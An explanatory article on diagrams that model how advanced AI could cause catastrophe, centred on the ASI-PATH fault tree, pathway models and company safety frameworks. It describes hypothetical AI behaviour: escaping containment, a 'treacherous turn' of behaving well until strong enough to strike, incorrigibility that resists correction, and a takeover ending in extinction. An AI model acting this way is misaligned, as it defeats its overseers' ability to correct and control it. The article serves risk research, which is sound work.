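# Published causal and concept maps of how transformative AI could lead to catastrophe or human disempowerment

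## What a map of AI risk is and what its arrows mean

A map of AI risk is a diagram of how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe, or to people losing control of their future. Its boxes, usually called nodes, stand for events, claims or quantities, and arrows link them. Researchers have published such diagrams since 2016, using methods from nuclear engineering, decision analysis and the study of feedback. An arrow can mean "this has to happen first" in one diagram and "learning this should change your estimate of that" in another, which can confuse newcomers because the two arrows look alike. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. They add that when several groups draw the same scenario in different forms, comparing the results is a separate problem.

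### The outcomes on the maps

Most of the maps concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The worst outcome on them is an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on such risks, adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a good future. This includes a world in which everybody survives but can never recover.

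A decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to steer their own future. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could cause this in a single step. In gradual disempowerment, human influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks step by step as AI replaces human participation, without anyone seizing power.

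In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) present a fault tree called ASI-PATH. They assume for the sake of the model that disempowerment is not already a catastrophe, but they call this assumption contestable. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of control destroys humanity's potential would place the catastrophe one step earlier in the same diagram and get a higher probability.

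### One story and its numbers

A simple example helps compare the kinds of diagram. Competition between AI developers shortens safety testing, shorter testing makes an accident more likely, and an accident may lead to regulation.

The first link has some support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's cut in testing pressures the others to match it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds experimental evidence, but the race was short and stylised, and the main findings came from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered.

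| Diagram | A node is | An arrow or line means | Loops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability tree | a point where the future can go several ways | "splits into", with a probability | no |
| Fault tree | an event or condition | "needed for" or "enough for", depending on the gate | no |
| Influence diagram | an uncertain quantity, a decision or a goal | "knowing this changes the estimate of that" | no, except through a time lag |
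| Causal loop diagram | a quantity that can rise or fall | "moves that the same way" or "the opposite way" | yes |
| System dynamics model | a quantity that builds up or drains, a rate, or a factor | "flows into" or "enters the equation for" | yes |

The story also needs probabilities, which are invented here. There is a 60% chance that competition is intense. The chance that developers cut testing short is 70% if competition is intense and 20% if it is mild. The chance of an accident is 10% after short testing and 2% after full testing. The chance of regulation is 50% after an accident and 10% without one.

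All of these except the first are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is true. The overall probability is the average across the cases, weighted by the probability of each case. The probability of short testing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%, and the probability of an accident is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 6%.

### Probability trees

A probability tree begins at a single point and splits into branches that exclude one another, so exactly one path through it comes true. Engineers use a similar diagram, the event tree, which begins with a mishap, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works.

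The racing story has four yes-or-no questions, so its tree has sixteen end points. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. For example, the path with intense competition, short testing, an accident and then regulation has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.1%. The probabilities of the eight end points that include an accident add up to the same 6% as before.

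Each probability on a path must be conditional on all the steps before it, a rule that NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) sets out for accident sequences. Multiplying the four overall probabilities instead (60%, 50%, 6% and 12.4%) would give about 0.2%, a tenth of the right answer, because each step in this story makes the next more likely. Published formulas for AI risk also use conditional probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes one with three factors: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it given that it exists, and that harm follows given the misuse.

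Trees get big quickly. A tree with only four variables and three branches at each has 121 nodes, according to *Simple influence diagram*, a guide from the modelling-software maker Lumina. Trees also force continuous quantities into a few categories, so "short testing" covers both one week and ten. They can hide how variables are related, too. In the racing tree, the 10% chance of an accident after short testing appears under both intense and mild competition, and readers have to notice that the two figures match to learn that competition affects the chance of an accident only through testing.

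### Fault trees

An analyst draws a fault tree by working backward from a bad outcome, called the top event. Below it, the analyst writes the immediate events that are necessary and sufficient to produce it, then the immediate causes of those events. In NASA's example, the top event is that a faucet gives no water. The analyst writes down that either the faucet has failed or no water is reaching it before moving one step up the pipe. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which it used alongside event trees.

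Gates join the events. An event above an AND gate requires all of the events directly below the gate, while an OR gate requires only one of them.

In the racing story, an accident requires a dangerous flaw in the system AND tests that miss it. Suppose one system in five has such a flaw, shortened tests miss half of all flaws, and full tests miss a tenth. Half of all systems get the shortened tests, so tests miss 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% of flaws. The AND gate multiplies the two probabilities, so the chance of an accident is again 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

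The two ways of missing a flaw exclude each other, so adding their probabilities works for that OR gate. When both inputs can happen together, addition counts the overlap twice. Suppose criminals could also cause an accident by stealing the model, with an independent probability of 5%. The total is then 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or 10.7%, slightly less than the 11% that addition gives. Engineers mostly ignore that gap because their failure probabilities tend to be below 10%. People's estimates of AI risk can be far larger, which makes the error larger too. Independent routes of 40% and 30% add up to 70%, but their combined probability is 58%.

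A fault tree is most useful for listing the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event, which engineers call minimal cut sets. The analyst can do this without any numbers. Here there are three: a flaw that short tests miss, a flaw that full tests miss, and theft. Theft alone is enough to produce the top event, so it deserves a look first.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate assumes that the inputs are independent. NASA warns that one manufacturing defect can disable a whole set of identical backup valves at once. Similarly, AI developers in a hurry could both introduce more flaws and shorten the tests that would find them. If 30% of the systems with short testing have a flaw and 10% of the others do, the overall flaw rate is still 20%, but the probability of an accident rises from 6% to 8%.

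Two parts of the racing story, competition and regulation, fit poorly in a fault tree. Competition makes short testing more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, and a gate can't express that well. Regulation comes after the top event, so the tree leaves it out. The tree also describes only one system at one time.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram of the story has four nodes in a row, for competition, testing, accident and regulation. The modeller can add a decision, such as whether to require a minimum testing period, and a goal for judging the results. An influence diagram without decisions or goals is a Bayesian network.

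The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built its map in Analytica, a program made by Lumina. Lumina defines an arrow from A to B as meaning that knowing A would directly affect one's belief about B. A need not cause B, since an arrow may run from a piece of evidence to the claim it supports.

We can also reason against the arrows, from an effect to its cause. An accident has probability 7.6% under intense competition and 3.6% under mild competition. If we don't know how intense competition is and an accident happens, the probability that competition was intense rises from 60% to 0.6 × 0.076 / 0.06 = 76%.

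Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, with one row for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2022), in *Systems Mapping*, observe that the leftover probabilities in such a table represent everything the modeller did not draw. The 2% chance of an accident after full testing is one of these. The tables grow quickly. A node with arrows from three others, each with three states, needs 27 rows, and an expert has to fill them in.

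Missing arrows deserve more attention than they usually get. Shachter points out in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that a missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one. An arrow means only that one thing might be relevant to another, while a missing arrow means that it is not, once the nodes in between are known. The racing diagram has no direct arrow from competition to accident, which implies that competition affects accidents only through the length of testing. The case of the hurried developers, who also build in more flaws, contradicts this, so the diagram needs a direct arrow.

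If competition points to regulation in a map that calculates probabilities, regulation cannot point back to competition. Each node is calculated after the nodes that feed it, so a loop has no starting point. Modellers avoid the loop by copying nodes for each time period, so that regulation this year affects competition next year. The modelling software Analytica also permits a loop only if it includes a time lag. Copying nodes works well enough for one loop over a few years, but a dozen loops over several decades make the diagram very large.

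### Causal loop diagrams

Some risks have no obvious sequence of steps whose probabilities can be multiplied. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Gradual disempowerment is one such risk, and loops are the natural way to draw it.

The nodes of a causal loop diagram are quantities that can go up or down, such as the intensity of competition, weeks of testing, accidents per year, and strictness of regulation. A plus sign on an arrow means the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. A plus from accidents to regulation therefore means that more accidents lead to stricter rules and fewer accidents lead to laxer ones. SERC's *Using Causal Loop Diagrams to depict feedback loops*, a teaching guide, warns that students tend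 to read plus as "goes up".

*The Young Adult Sleep model*, a causal loop diagram of mental health, gives the usual rule for classifying a loop: an odd number of minus signs makes it balancing, so that a change comes back to reduce itself, and otherwise it is reinforcing. In the racing story, competition lowers testing (minus), testing lowers accidents (minus), accidents raise regulation (plus) and regulation lowers competition (minus). This loop has three minus signs, so it is balancing. A critic who believes that regulation would intensify the race would change only the last sign, to plus, which makes the loop reinforcing.

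If a map gives each of two rivals its own node for testing, less testing by one leads to less by the other, which leads the first to cut further. That loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. A high shared risk may also slow the race without a regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that face a common risk of disaster, in which the firms race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high.

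The diagram doesn't show which feedback loop will dominate, or how soon. *Long drives and red tape*, which maps rural veterans' access to medical care, explains that the arrows record what the people who made the diagram believe. Calling a map "causal" therefore doesn't mean that its causal links have been established. Extinction is an awkward node because it can't go up and then back down.

### System dynamics models

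A system dynamics model expresses the loops as equations. Its main nodes are stocks, which are quantities that build up or drain away, and flows, which are the rates at which they do so. A computer starts from a set of values and calculates how they change step by step. The best-known example is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on population, industry and natural resources.

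For the racing story, let the stock be W, the weeks of testing before a release, starting at 20. Competition removes a fifth of it each year. Accidents happen at a rate of 10/W a year, and regulators respond to each by adding four weeks:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - 0.2\,W_t + 4 \times \frac{10}{W_t}$$

Testing falls to 18 weeks, then 16.6, and levels off at about 14, with roughly 0.7 accidents a year. If the rules instead take three years to arrive, testing drops to about 10 weeks, accidents approach one a year, and the late rules push testing up to nearly 16 weeks before it settles at 14. The loop and its signs are the same in both runs, so you need the equations to work out how deep the dip is.

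They also require a number for everything, and every number above is made up. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn note that such simulations can seem true because they run, even though the results depend on many assumptions. The toy model has a worse defect for studying AI catastrophe. Its regulators learn from accidents, which average 0.7 a year, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. Modellers can add chance events, including one that ends the run, but they have to decide to do so.

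### Three tests

It is useful to ask what each map made clear, what it left out, and which parts reasoning or events have shown to be wrong. Ranking the maps by the probability they produce would be pointless, because they are such different kinds of diagram.

A diagram can make a mistaken assumption easier to see than algebra does, as a case from outside AI shows. Shachter recounts that the accepted model of contract bidding, from 1956, assumed that once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids give it no further information about what the contract is worth. In a diagram, this assumption appears as a missing connection between the rivals' bids and the contract's value. The winning bidder is often the one that overestimated most, and oil companies lost many millions on leases in the Gulf of Mexico before three analysts found the mistake in 1971.

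A map's omissions are easier to excuse when its author lists them. Convergence Analysis says it did not design its diagrams of paths to existential catastrophe to capture feedback loops, slow catastrophes or interactions between risks. An omission is a serious flaw when the map's conclusion depends on it, as the 6% figure above depended on ignoring hurry.

It is harder to show that a map is wrong. Reasoning alone can reveal that branches overlap or that events treated as independent are not. Events can contradict a firm forecast, and Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times the usual damages when actual damages have not risen. But one accident does not refute a probability estimate of 6%, and if extinction occurred, nobody would be alive to check the forecast. Most of the usable evidence therefore concerns nodes nearer the start of the map, such as whether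 competition shortens testing and whether accidents lead to new rules.

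## Fault trees and step-by-step pathways to catastrophe

ASI-PATH, the fault tree that Barrett and Baum published in 2016, maps one way an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could take control from humanity and then cause a global catastrophe. An ASI is an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. In this scenario, it arises through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a more intelligent AI, which then builds an even more intelligent one. The system that starts this process is called a "seed AI", and the series of improvements is called a "takeoff".

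The drawing combines a fault tree with an influence diagram. The fault tree's vertical lines lead up from causes to the event they produce. Horizontal arrows from the influence diagram run from a decision, such as setting up a review board, to the events it might affect. Every event in the tree either happens or doesn't. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought rigorous ones would need far more research.

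### Six conditions

Two requirements stand just below the top event. A superintelligence has to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it then has to act unsafely. Each requirement has three conditions of its own, so the catastrophe needs all six of these:

1. It is possible to reach superintelligence through a takeoff.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains its decisive advantage.
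4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Researchers were already arguing about several of these conditions, and the tree shows where each argument fits. Those who doubt that people could ever build a human-level AI dispute the first condition. Others dispute the fifth because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would see the advantages of cooperation and become altruistic. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued instead that an AI whose only goal was to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom held that nothing could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the sixth condition holds whenever the third does, so it gives no extra protection.

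### Seed AIs and containment

Barrett and Baum divide seed AIs into whole brain emulations, new designs, and all others. Emulation requires scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. The new designs have four branches. The first is an AI at about human level in all respects, which might also emerge from a network of lesser AIs. The second is Bostrom's "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but talented at programming and AI research. The third is neuromorphic AI, which copies part of the brain, perhaps its patterns of thought without its motives. The fourth covers any other new design.

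There are two kinds of containment. Takeoff limits keep an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence, and superintelligence containment keeps an existing superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. A takeoff can be hard, meaning too fast for people to intervene, or soft, meaning slow enough that they have time to. Either kind can result from more hardware, faster hardware or better software, so takeoff limits can fail in six ways. Superintelligence containment fails if the developers never used any or if the AI escapes it.

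Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how the two defences combine. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* superintelligence containment fails, but then restate this as a takeoff happening *and* nobody containing the resulting superintelligence. The restatement fits their definition of containment better, since either defence would be enough to deny the AI its advantage. If each defence independently has a 70% chance of failing, using an OR gate instead of an AND gate nearly doubles the estimated chance that containment fails, from 49% to 91%.

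### Thirty ways to fail at safe goals

Barrett and Baum drew two alternative trees for the fourth condition because researchers disagreed about what it would take to give an AI safe goals. The first tree sorts attempts to do this by school of thought. One school wanted mathematical proof before launch, for example that the AI's goals would stay the same as it improved itself. Another wanted trainers to reward and punish the AI as it grew, somewhat as parents do with children. This approach needs a soft takeoff, since a hard one leaves no time for training. A third branch covers all other approaches. Today's companies train their models with feedback, which is closer to the second school, and none proves before launch that a model's goals are safe.

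Each of the three branches can fail in the same five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a fault, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Barrett and Baum drew these failures once, as module X, and put the letter X under each branch. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, and they drew these two options once as module Y. Written out in full, the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes.

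Any one of the ten failures under a branch defeats that branch. For all human attempts to fail, presumably all three branches have to fail, and a branch that nobody tries counts as failed. That gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would defeat every attempt. This number is less informative than it looks because a single philosophical error about what people value could ruin all three approaches at once, which is hard to see when the failures are drawn as thirty separate boxes.

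### The "AND/OR?" gates

The second tree sorts attempts by specific measure, in two groups. The first group covers four kinds of measure that builders can put into a seed AI before launch: goals that will be safe once it is superintelligent, goals that stay stable, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. The second group covers measures that people take during takeoff. There is no group for measures taken after takeoff, because Barrett and Baum assume that nobody can correct a superintelligence.

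They labelled two gates in this tree "AND/OR?" because they did not know which was right. The upper gate joins the built-in measures to the measures during takeoff. A fault tree tracks failures, so AND is the more hopeful reading, since it means that success in either group is enough for safety. OR means that a failure in either group is enough to cause overall failure, so both must succeed. For instance, training during takeoff may work only on a system whose builders made it open to training, which favours OR. The same uncertainty applies to the lower gate, which joins the four built-in measures. A builder who can keep adjusting an AI's goals may not need them to be stable, but safe goals are useless if they later drift.

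In an example with invented numbers, changing the upper gate from AND to OR triples the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the five other conditions have probabilities of 90% (takeoff is possible), 70% (people create a seed AI), 50% (containment fails), 80% (the AI doesn't correct its own goals) and 90% (nothing deters it), each given that the others hold. Their product is 22.7%. Suppose also that the built-in measures and the measures during takeoff each have a 50% chance of failing, independently. With AND, human attempts fail 25% of the time and the probability of catastrophe is 5.7%. With OR, they fail 75% of the time and the probability is 17%.

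The lower gate widens the range. If each of the four built-in measures has a 50% chance of failing, the group fails 6% of the time with an AND gate and 94% of the time with an OR gate.

| Lower gate | Upper gate | Human attempts fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 3% | 0.7% |
| OR | AND | 47% | 10.6% |
| AND | OR | 53% | 12.0% |
| OR | OR | 97% | 22.0% |

The highest result is 31 times the lowest, even though each measure is equally reliable in all four rows. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability and averaging. Equal weights here give 11.3%, which hides a disagreement about whether the risk is below 1% or above 20%. That disagreement depends on whether the measures can replace one another, a technical question that research might answer. Surveying experts about each measure's failure rate would not settle it.

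The range also depends on the failures being independent. If the two groups at the upper gate always fail together, AND and OR gates both give 50%.

### Where interventions attach

Barrett and Baum attach five interventions to the tree. Review boards, which they compare to the US government's review of risky biomedical research, have arrows to each type of seed AI and to the creation of an ASI without containment. Enhancing human abilities applies to soft takeoffs, in which people might keep pace with the AI. Confinement (restrictions built into the AI system) and enforcement (other AIs restraining it) both apply to escape. Encouraging safety research has arrows to all 30 bottom nodes of the first goal-safety tree.

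Because the diagram has many separate arrows, it can show an intervention working well in one place and badly in another. Barrett and Baum suggest that a review board might stop a large neuromorphic project but have less effect on an AI that emerges from existing networks. Boards might also miss secret projects or have no authority over projects abroad.

The arrows have no plus or minus signs, so the diagram can't show that an intervention helps at one node and harms at another. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) gives confinement as an example. Cutting an AI off from the world makes it easier to contain, which lowers the probability of the third condition. But it may also keep the AI from learning human values through contact with people, and so raise the probability of the fourth.

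### Two experts, one tree

The 2017 paper also assigned numbers to the six conditions. Baum and colleagues used a published dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which concerns three of the conditions.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about containment. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel thought an AI with bad values would reveal them before it learned to lie well, which the paper calls the "sordid stumble". They also disagreed about whether humans could make an AI's goals safe, with Bostrom considering human values very hard to instil and Goertzel considering them only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts. As for whether an AI would make its own goals safe, Bostrom expected it to protect its goals from change, while Goertzel thought superintelligent minds might converge on similar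 values.

Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability, then weighted the two experts by how plausible they found each argument.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

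With the other three conditions set to certain for convenience, the product is about 25%. Bostrom's figures alone give 51%, Goertzel's alone give 10%, and weighting the two equally gives 26%.

The figures are the paper's interpretation of the two experts' views, and neither expert supplied them. Baum and colleagues thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain, which would lower the result, and warned that some estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If both experts were mistaken, the result could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

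The calculation is more useful for identifying which dispute matters. The low weight on the treacherous turn rests partly on the observation that the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from being able to outwit people with elaborate lies, which is a weak basis for judging later systems. But reversing that weight raises the total only from 25% to 29%, because the paper put the two experts just 0.1 apart on containment. Reversing the weight on the third row, about whether an AI would improve its own values, cuts the total to 15%.

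The same product can be used as a rough test of whether strict confinement would reduce the total risk. If confinement lowered the chance of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.4 but raised the chance of failing to make goals safe from 0.55, the total risk would still fall as long as the latter stayed below 0.70. Nobody has measured either effect.

### What the tree assumes

ASI-PATH covers only catastrophes that pass through a takeover by a superintelligence, a limit that Barrett and Baum state openly. Its top event is therefore only one part of the risk from AI. Catastrophe could also occur without a decisive strategic advantage if people misuse weaker systems, several AIs cause a disaster that none of them planned, or humans gradually lose influence.

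The requirement for a seed AI is a more awkward restriction, because people and AI systems might reach superintelligence through years of joint work, without any one system that could improve itself alone. The tree allows for human involvement during a soft takeoff, but it still includes a point at which somebody creates a seed AI.

Barrett and Baum assume that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe, and this assumption greatly affects the result. Without it, only the first three conditions matter, so the disputed gates no longer count. With the invented numbers above, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5%, instead of 5.7% or 17%. The arrow from safety research to safe goals no longer counts either, because even a benevolent superintelligence would have taken control. Review boards and containment would be the main protections left. Two people who agree on every probability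 in the tree could therefore fund different work if they disagree about this assumption.

The tree also has no node for when the seed AI is built, although the date affects the third and fourth conditions in opposite directions. Barrett and Baum report arguments that an earlier seed AI would run on weaker hardware and take off more slowly, which would make it easier to contain. But an earlier date would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

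### Coding agents and the seed-AI branch

Ten years later, the self-improvement specialist looks like the seed-AI branch closest to reality, since AI companies now use coding agents to do part of their own research. "Specialist" fits only loosely, because the same models are also strong at mathematics and much else. Companies build the leading systems by training models on large amounts of data, not by emulating brains.

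The evidence on how much these agents contribute is recent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Performance varies greatly by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, which runs finished models.

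METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of tasks that models can do, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the update adds much longer tasks. Models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

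These tests cover single tasks. METR studied whether AI is speeding up the whole R&D process inside Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the gain. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

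A tree whose nodes are either true or false can't easily represent a doubling of speed with people still directing the work. The node "People create a seed AI" is no longer clearly false, but it isn't clearly true yet. It would have been better for the node to measure the rate of acceleration than to describe an event.

The tree separates two questions that are easy to conflate: whether people will create an AI that can do AI research, and whether such an AI would take off. Davidson (2026) makes the same distinction in *Updates from METR report*. The METR report made him expect full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but it changed his view less on whether automation would lead to accelerating progress towards superintelligence.

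Davidson breaks the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the new evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link. The second is less certain, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in computing power rules out the strictest views of how much computing power limits research, but it could still become a bottleneck later. In ASI-PATH's terms, Davidson has raised his estimate for the second condition a lot and for the first only moderately.

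### Hazard, event, consequence

Risk managers now use a simpler kind of pathway, which runs from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event to a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies it to six risks and draws one example scenario as a flowchart. It also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or many cause it.

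| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where mitigations attach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | a model with relevant abilities | release of an agent | mass injury and death | the model's abilities; the response to an outbreak |
| Cyber offence | a model skilled at attacks | a cyberattack | damage to infrastructure and supply chains | the model's abilities; defences; limiting the damage |
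| Sudden loss of control | a superintelligent AI | the AI builds weapons | human extinction | mostly before anyone builds the AI |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | people lose autonomy | society's use of AI; support for people's needs |
| Environmental | energy-hungry data centres | more use of high-carbon energy | environmental harm | efficiency; clean energy; carbon removal |
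| Geopolitical | unstable relations between states | almost any trigger | war | relations between states |

Sudden loss of control is the risk closest to ASI-PATH. In Chin's chain, developers build and deploy a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with human interests and which is competent enough to carry out its own plans. It acts in the physical world by making biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Chin takes the story from a work of fiction and accepts that some readers will find the ending unrealistic.

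The argument behind the chain rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that power is useful for most goals, so such a system would tend to seek it. Neither thesis explains how the deaths would happen, and Chin notes that people who make this argument rarely explain it either.

ASI-PATH and Chin's chain detail different stages of the path to catastrophe. Most of Barrett and Baum's tree covers how containment and goal safety might fail, and it ends at "unsafe" actions. Chin summarizes those failures as "misaligned and competent" and continues to the physical harm. The earlier steps are more useful for prevention. Chin places the mitigations for this risk mainly before the AI exists, for example by halting development when models approach a dangerous level of automated research.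 The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic bears directly on when models would approach that level.

Chin's arrows mean "can lead to". Without gates, a reader can't tell whether a step is necessary or can be bypassed, so blocking one step may not prevent the harm. The format best suits misuse, where an attacker has to complete a series of tasks. It suits gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk less well. Chin classes both as non-linear, meaning driven by feedback and cascades, but describes each as a one-way sequence.

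Each flowchart covers a single scenario, and Chin neither claims that the scenarios are representative nor gives them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gap cannot be fully closed, because nobody can list all the catastrophes that AI might cause. ASI-PATH covers unknown possibilities with catch-all boxes, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". These keep the logic complete, but anyone calculating a total probability has to assign a probability to something nobody has described.

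Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group keep writing detailed scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost. They point to American terrorism insurers, who already estimate their losses from invented attacks. The process would gradually shrink the catch-all boxes but never empty them.

### Causal pathways in company frameworks

Companies that build advanced AI have a practical reason to draw such pathways. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve of them published safety frameworks explaining how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria derived from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%.

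Only two of the twelve companies, Meta (which scored 41% on risk modelling) and xAI (31%), published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Meta sets out a scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent and lists abilities that would enable it. xAI divides the misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons into five steps. Stelling and colleagues consider this breakdown the best current practice. None of the twelve published a probability or severity for any pathway, and none committed to updating its risk models with findings from red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model cause harm.

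A company that publishes a pathway to catastrophe may still say little about how it would prevent one. xAI had the second-highest score for risk modelling but the lowest, 5%, for treating risks. Stelling and colleagues judged only the documents, so a company may do more or less than its document says. Some of the documents have since changed, including Anthropic's, which was replaced in February 2026.

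Measures against loss of control, the subject of ASI-PATH, are the weakest of the measures for treating risks. Their median score was 6%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30%. Google DeepMind set no level of acceptable risk for misaligned AI, saying that its thresholds in that area were still exploratory.

OpenAI's framework contains something close to a measurable version of ASI-PATH's seed-AI node. One of its thresholds for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, measured in jumps like the one between two generations of its models. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, uses a different measure and baseline, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The framework commits OpenAI to halting further development at critical thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave that commitment 50%, a mark no other company exceeded.

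## The 2019 diagram of disputed hypotheses in AI alignment

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps the questions on which alignment researchers disagreed, whereas ASI-PATH maps the events that would have to happen before a catastrophe. Cottier and Shah use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to reliably do, or at least try to do, what its overseer intends. They were looking for cruxes, which are disputed questions whose answers would change somebody's conclusion.

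The diagram has fifteen hypotheses, each worded as a question, along with boxes for arguments, catastrophic scenarios and approaches to research. Some arrows are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", often with a short reason. "Defer" is for people who think a question is still too unclear to answer. Cottier and Shah left out premises that hardly anyone in the field disputed, such as the orthogonality thesis, so the diagram may omit important premises.

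The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical implications. As an invented example, suppose the first human-level AI has an 80% chance of being a goal-directed agent if agents have a big commercial advantage, and a 40% chance if they don't. Suppose also that its builders have a 50% chance of needing something close to a proof of safety if it is an agent, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Learning that the commercial advantage exists then raises the chance that the AI is an agent by 40 percentage points, but raises the chance that its builders need near-proof by only 16 points, from 26% to 42%. If the arrows were logical implications, both chances would rise to 100%.

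### From "Agentive AGI?" to near-proof

In the diagram, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The question "Agentive AGI?" is whether the first such system will be best understood as a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent.

People might build an agent on purpose, because agents are more efficient or easier to think about, or they might get one by accident. Training is a search for a system that scores well, and it may produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve its own goal. Researchers call this mesa-optimisation. Cottier and Shah's example is natural selection, which optimised for reproduction and produced humans, who often pursue pleasure instead. Another hypothesis, "Convergent rationality?", is that any sufficiently capable AI ends up behaving like a rational agent.

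In the diagram, answering "yes" to "Agentive AGI?" leads to the problem labeled "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence". A corrigible AI tries to help its overseer and to learn what the overseer wants. An incorrigible AI resists correction because it would interfere with the AI's goal.

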